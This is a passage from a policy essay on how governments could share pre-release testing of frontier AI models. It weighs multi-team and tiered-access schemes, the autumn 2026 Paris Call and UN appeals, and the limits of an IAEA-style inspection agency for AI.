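The example so far leaves out mistakes. If each team has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw, three independent teams will all miss it only 2.7% of the time. Independence therefore lowers the chance that every team misses a flaw, even though it raises the chance of a leak. Hurel and colleagues cite an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which expects outside testers to confirm a developer's own results, try different methods and add capacity that the developer lacks. A single tester can confirm results and add capacity, but a variety of methods requires more than one team.

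Three teams would be a reasonable compromise under these assumptions. The chance of a leak would be about 6%, and the teams could finish their tests within 30 days even if they took turns. The benefit of having three teams would shrink if they all used the same benchmarks, since they would tend to miss the same things.

### Designs between the two

Governments could get much of the benefit of a shared scheme without giving every member access to the model. The simplest way is for one institute to test the model and send the results to the others, as Britain did for the United States with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The developer then deals with only one tester, and the partners still learn about dangers before launch.

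However, the partners would depend on what the lead tester thought to examine and chose to pass on. They could fill gaps by writing tests for the lead to run. Australia could supply a simulation of a control system used in its power stations, and South Korea could supply dangerous requests in Korean. They would get scores back without needing access to the model, but Australia would have to show another government where it thinks its power stations are weak.

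A joint team at one secure site would address the problem of trust more directly. Testers from several countries would travel to the site, and the weights would stay on one set of computers. Each member could see how the others ran their tests and check the records. The American TRAINS Taskforce works in a similar way, but within one government. American export law would apply if foreign testers worked directly with the weights. Limiting them to sending queries would raise fewer legal doubts but allow only shallower tests.

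Another approach is mutual recognition, in which governments accept each other's test results instead of repeating the tests. Since 1998, a growing group of countries has recognised computer security certificates for products tested under the Common Criteria, a shared evaluation standard. Members check each other's certification bodies so that companies can't shop for the most lenient one. But in 2014 they limited recognition mostly to the lighter levels of testing. Governments were less willing to rely on a foreign laboratory for the products that mattered most to their security than for routine checks.

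The same limit would probably apply to AI. A more basic obstacle is that governments have no agreed standard for certifying a frontier model. They would need to agree on what a test should measure and how much computing power to allow before one government could accept another's score. Mutual recognition might work sooner for narrow tests, such as whether safeguards work in a given language.

A scheme with tiers of access could include many countries without requiring equal trust in all of them. Hurel and colleagues want developers and testers to adopt common names for levels of access and to apply familiar security rules, such as giving each tester only the access the task requires and ending it on a fixed date. They wrote with private testing firms in mind, but governments could use the same approach. Suppose two of the ten institutes in the example above get deep access, each with a 2%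 risk of a leak, while the other eight can only send queries, each with a 0.2% risk. The chance of at least one leak falls from 18% to about 5.5%.

RUSI objects that it is unclear who sets the present tiers, on what published criteria, and what a country can do if it is placed unfavourably. The same objection would apply here. Unless these questions are answered, tiers would only formalise the existing division between Washington, London and everyone else. One answer would be to tie each tier to a security audit that any institute could take. Kenya could then earn deeper access by protecting its systems well, although it would still have to pay for the protection.

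Having a lead tester run its partners' tests seems the easiest of these designs to start, because it requires no new treaty or second copy of the model. The developer would still have to let the tester share the results, and the US government would have to tolerate the arrangement.

### What governments signed in autumn 2026

Governments issued three international appeals on frontier AI in about two months, and none gave anyone access to a model. On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement, reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

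The leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment, with "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain levels of capability. Of the three texts, this one makes the strongest demands. Its original signatories were mostly countries without a frontier developer. They included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

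The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, after a meeting Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace. Several leading companies joined, but they agreed to less. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. By the next day, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had also joined, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch list has nine companies and leaves out Japan's Sakana AI. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, allAfrica reports.

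US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Google's absence from the signatories matters because it is one of the three developers whose unreleased models Britain is known to have tested.

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also promised a public repository, which could hold test methods, benchmarks and results. This would help institutes that can't afford to design their own tests, and it gives the International Network a recognised role in making results comparable.

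The promise on access is much weaker. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives only Britain access to its models could therefore continue to do so. The declaration does not require testing before release or say that a government should do it.

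Signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. In a country with no such standards for frontier models, that commitment requires very little. The declaration contains no common limits on risk, no deadlines and no body to check whether anyone complies. The French group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement, Stanciuc reports. The use of the word "verification" also seems to have been unsettled, since it appears among the urgent priorities in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch text, but not in the Canadian one.

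Developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use", a commitment that goes further than most existing law. No public American or British rule requires this for models inside a laboratory. But the text gives outsiders no right to see the mechanism work, so they would have to take a company's word for it.

On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks, including common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He wanted them to finish the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

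The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, focused on investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. These measures might do more for testing in the Caribbean or East Africa than a right of access would, because a government without computers or specialists could not use an unreleased model even if it had one. That weekend, a UN scientific panel recommended that countries test models in their own languages to find out where the models are unsafe.

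The UN can offer wide membership, but it has little power over AI companies. General Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states, and the United States and China can each veto binding measures in the Security Council. A UN framework could still shape national laws, because many countries would rather copy a common text than write their own.

### An agency modelled on nuclear inspection

Proposals for an international AI agency usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. One of the more detailed, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), proposes that national governments first regulate their own developers. An International AI Agency would then harmonise those rules, monitor countries' compliance, and share the benefits of AI with members. The agency would grow out of the International Network in stages, starting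 with evaluations and ending with trial inspections of data centres.

To encourage countries to join, Belfield proposes a separate agreement under which only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import advanced chips. This copies the nuclear bargain, in which states that accept inspection get help with civilian nuclear power. The agency would have real influence over a country that wants to build large data centres with foreign chips, but less over the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, or over China if it can make enough of its own.

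The comparison with nuclear energy works best for hardware. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could count chips and check the total against company records. They might also send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, which would reply late if they were busy with an undeclared training run. This would show whether a chip was in use, but not what it was doing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development.

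The comparison with nuclear inspection is much weaker for the model itself. A country under full IAEA inspection declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts, weigh items, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If the country declares 50 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors find 42, the missing 8 kilograms are roughly what the agency treats as enough for one bomb. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

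No one knows in advance how much of a model is dangerous. A developer can make a finished model more capable with further training, and users can get more out of it by using more computing power, whereas the properties of plutonium don't change between inspections. Belfield accepts that the plan would be less attractive if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power.

The main difference between nuclear inspection and model testing is that a model tester has the dangerous capability during the test, whereas an inspector can verify plutonium without building a bomb. To learn whether a model can break into a company network, a tester has to let it try, preferably with its safeguards removed, and may come away with working attack code. An international agency that tested models would therefore need to be much more secure than one that checked records, and governments would worry that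 some of its staff were working for another country's intelligence service.

This suggests splitting the work. An international agency could check things that don't require using the model: whether the developer declared its training run and protects the weights properly, and whether qualified testers examined the model. It could also compare digital fingerprints of the weights to confirm that the version on sale is the one the testers saw. That would close the loophole in which a developer improves a model after testing without changing its name.

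National institutes or joint teams could do the testing. Chemical weapons inspection, which Belfield mentions as another precedent, already works similarly. The international agency in The Hague sends samples to member countries' laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests, and at least two of them analyse each sample separately. For AI, a developer could let two or three approved institutes test a model on its own servers, and an international AI agency would compare their reports.

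Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the strictest inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide for themselves which civilian sites to open. If AI followed the same pattern, an international AI agency would have its fullest powers in countries without frontier developers, and the United States and China would choose what it could inspect. Nuclear inspection also took decades to develop. The IAEA dates from 1957 and the NPT came into force in 1970, but the IAEA sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity only after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites.

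According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because governments hold their makers to account. In those industries, national regulators approve a reactor, an aircraft or a drug before anyone may use it, and international bodies mostly set common standards. That model would suit testing before release better than weapons inspection would, but it depends on the developers' home country having a regulator with the power to refuse approval.
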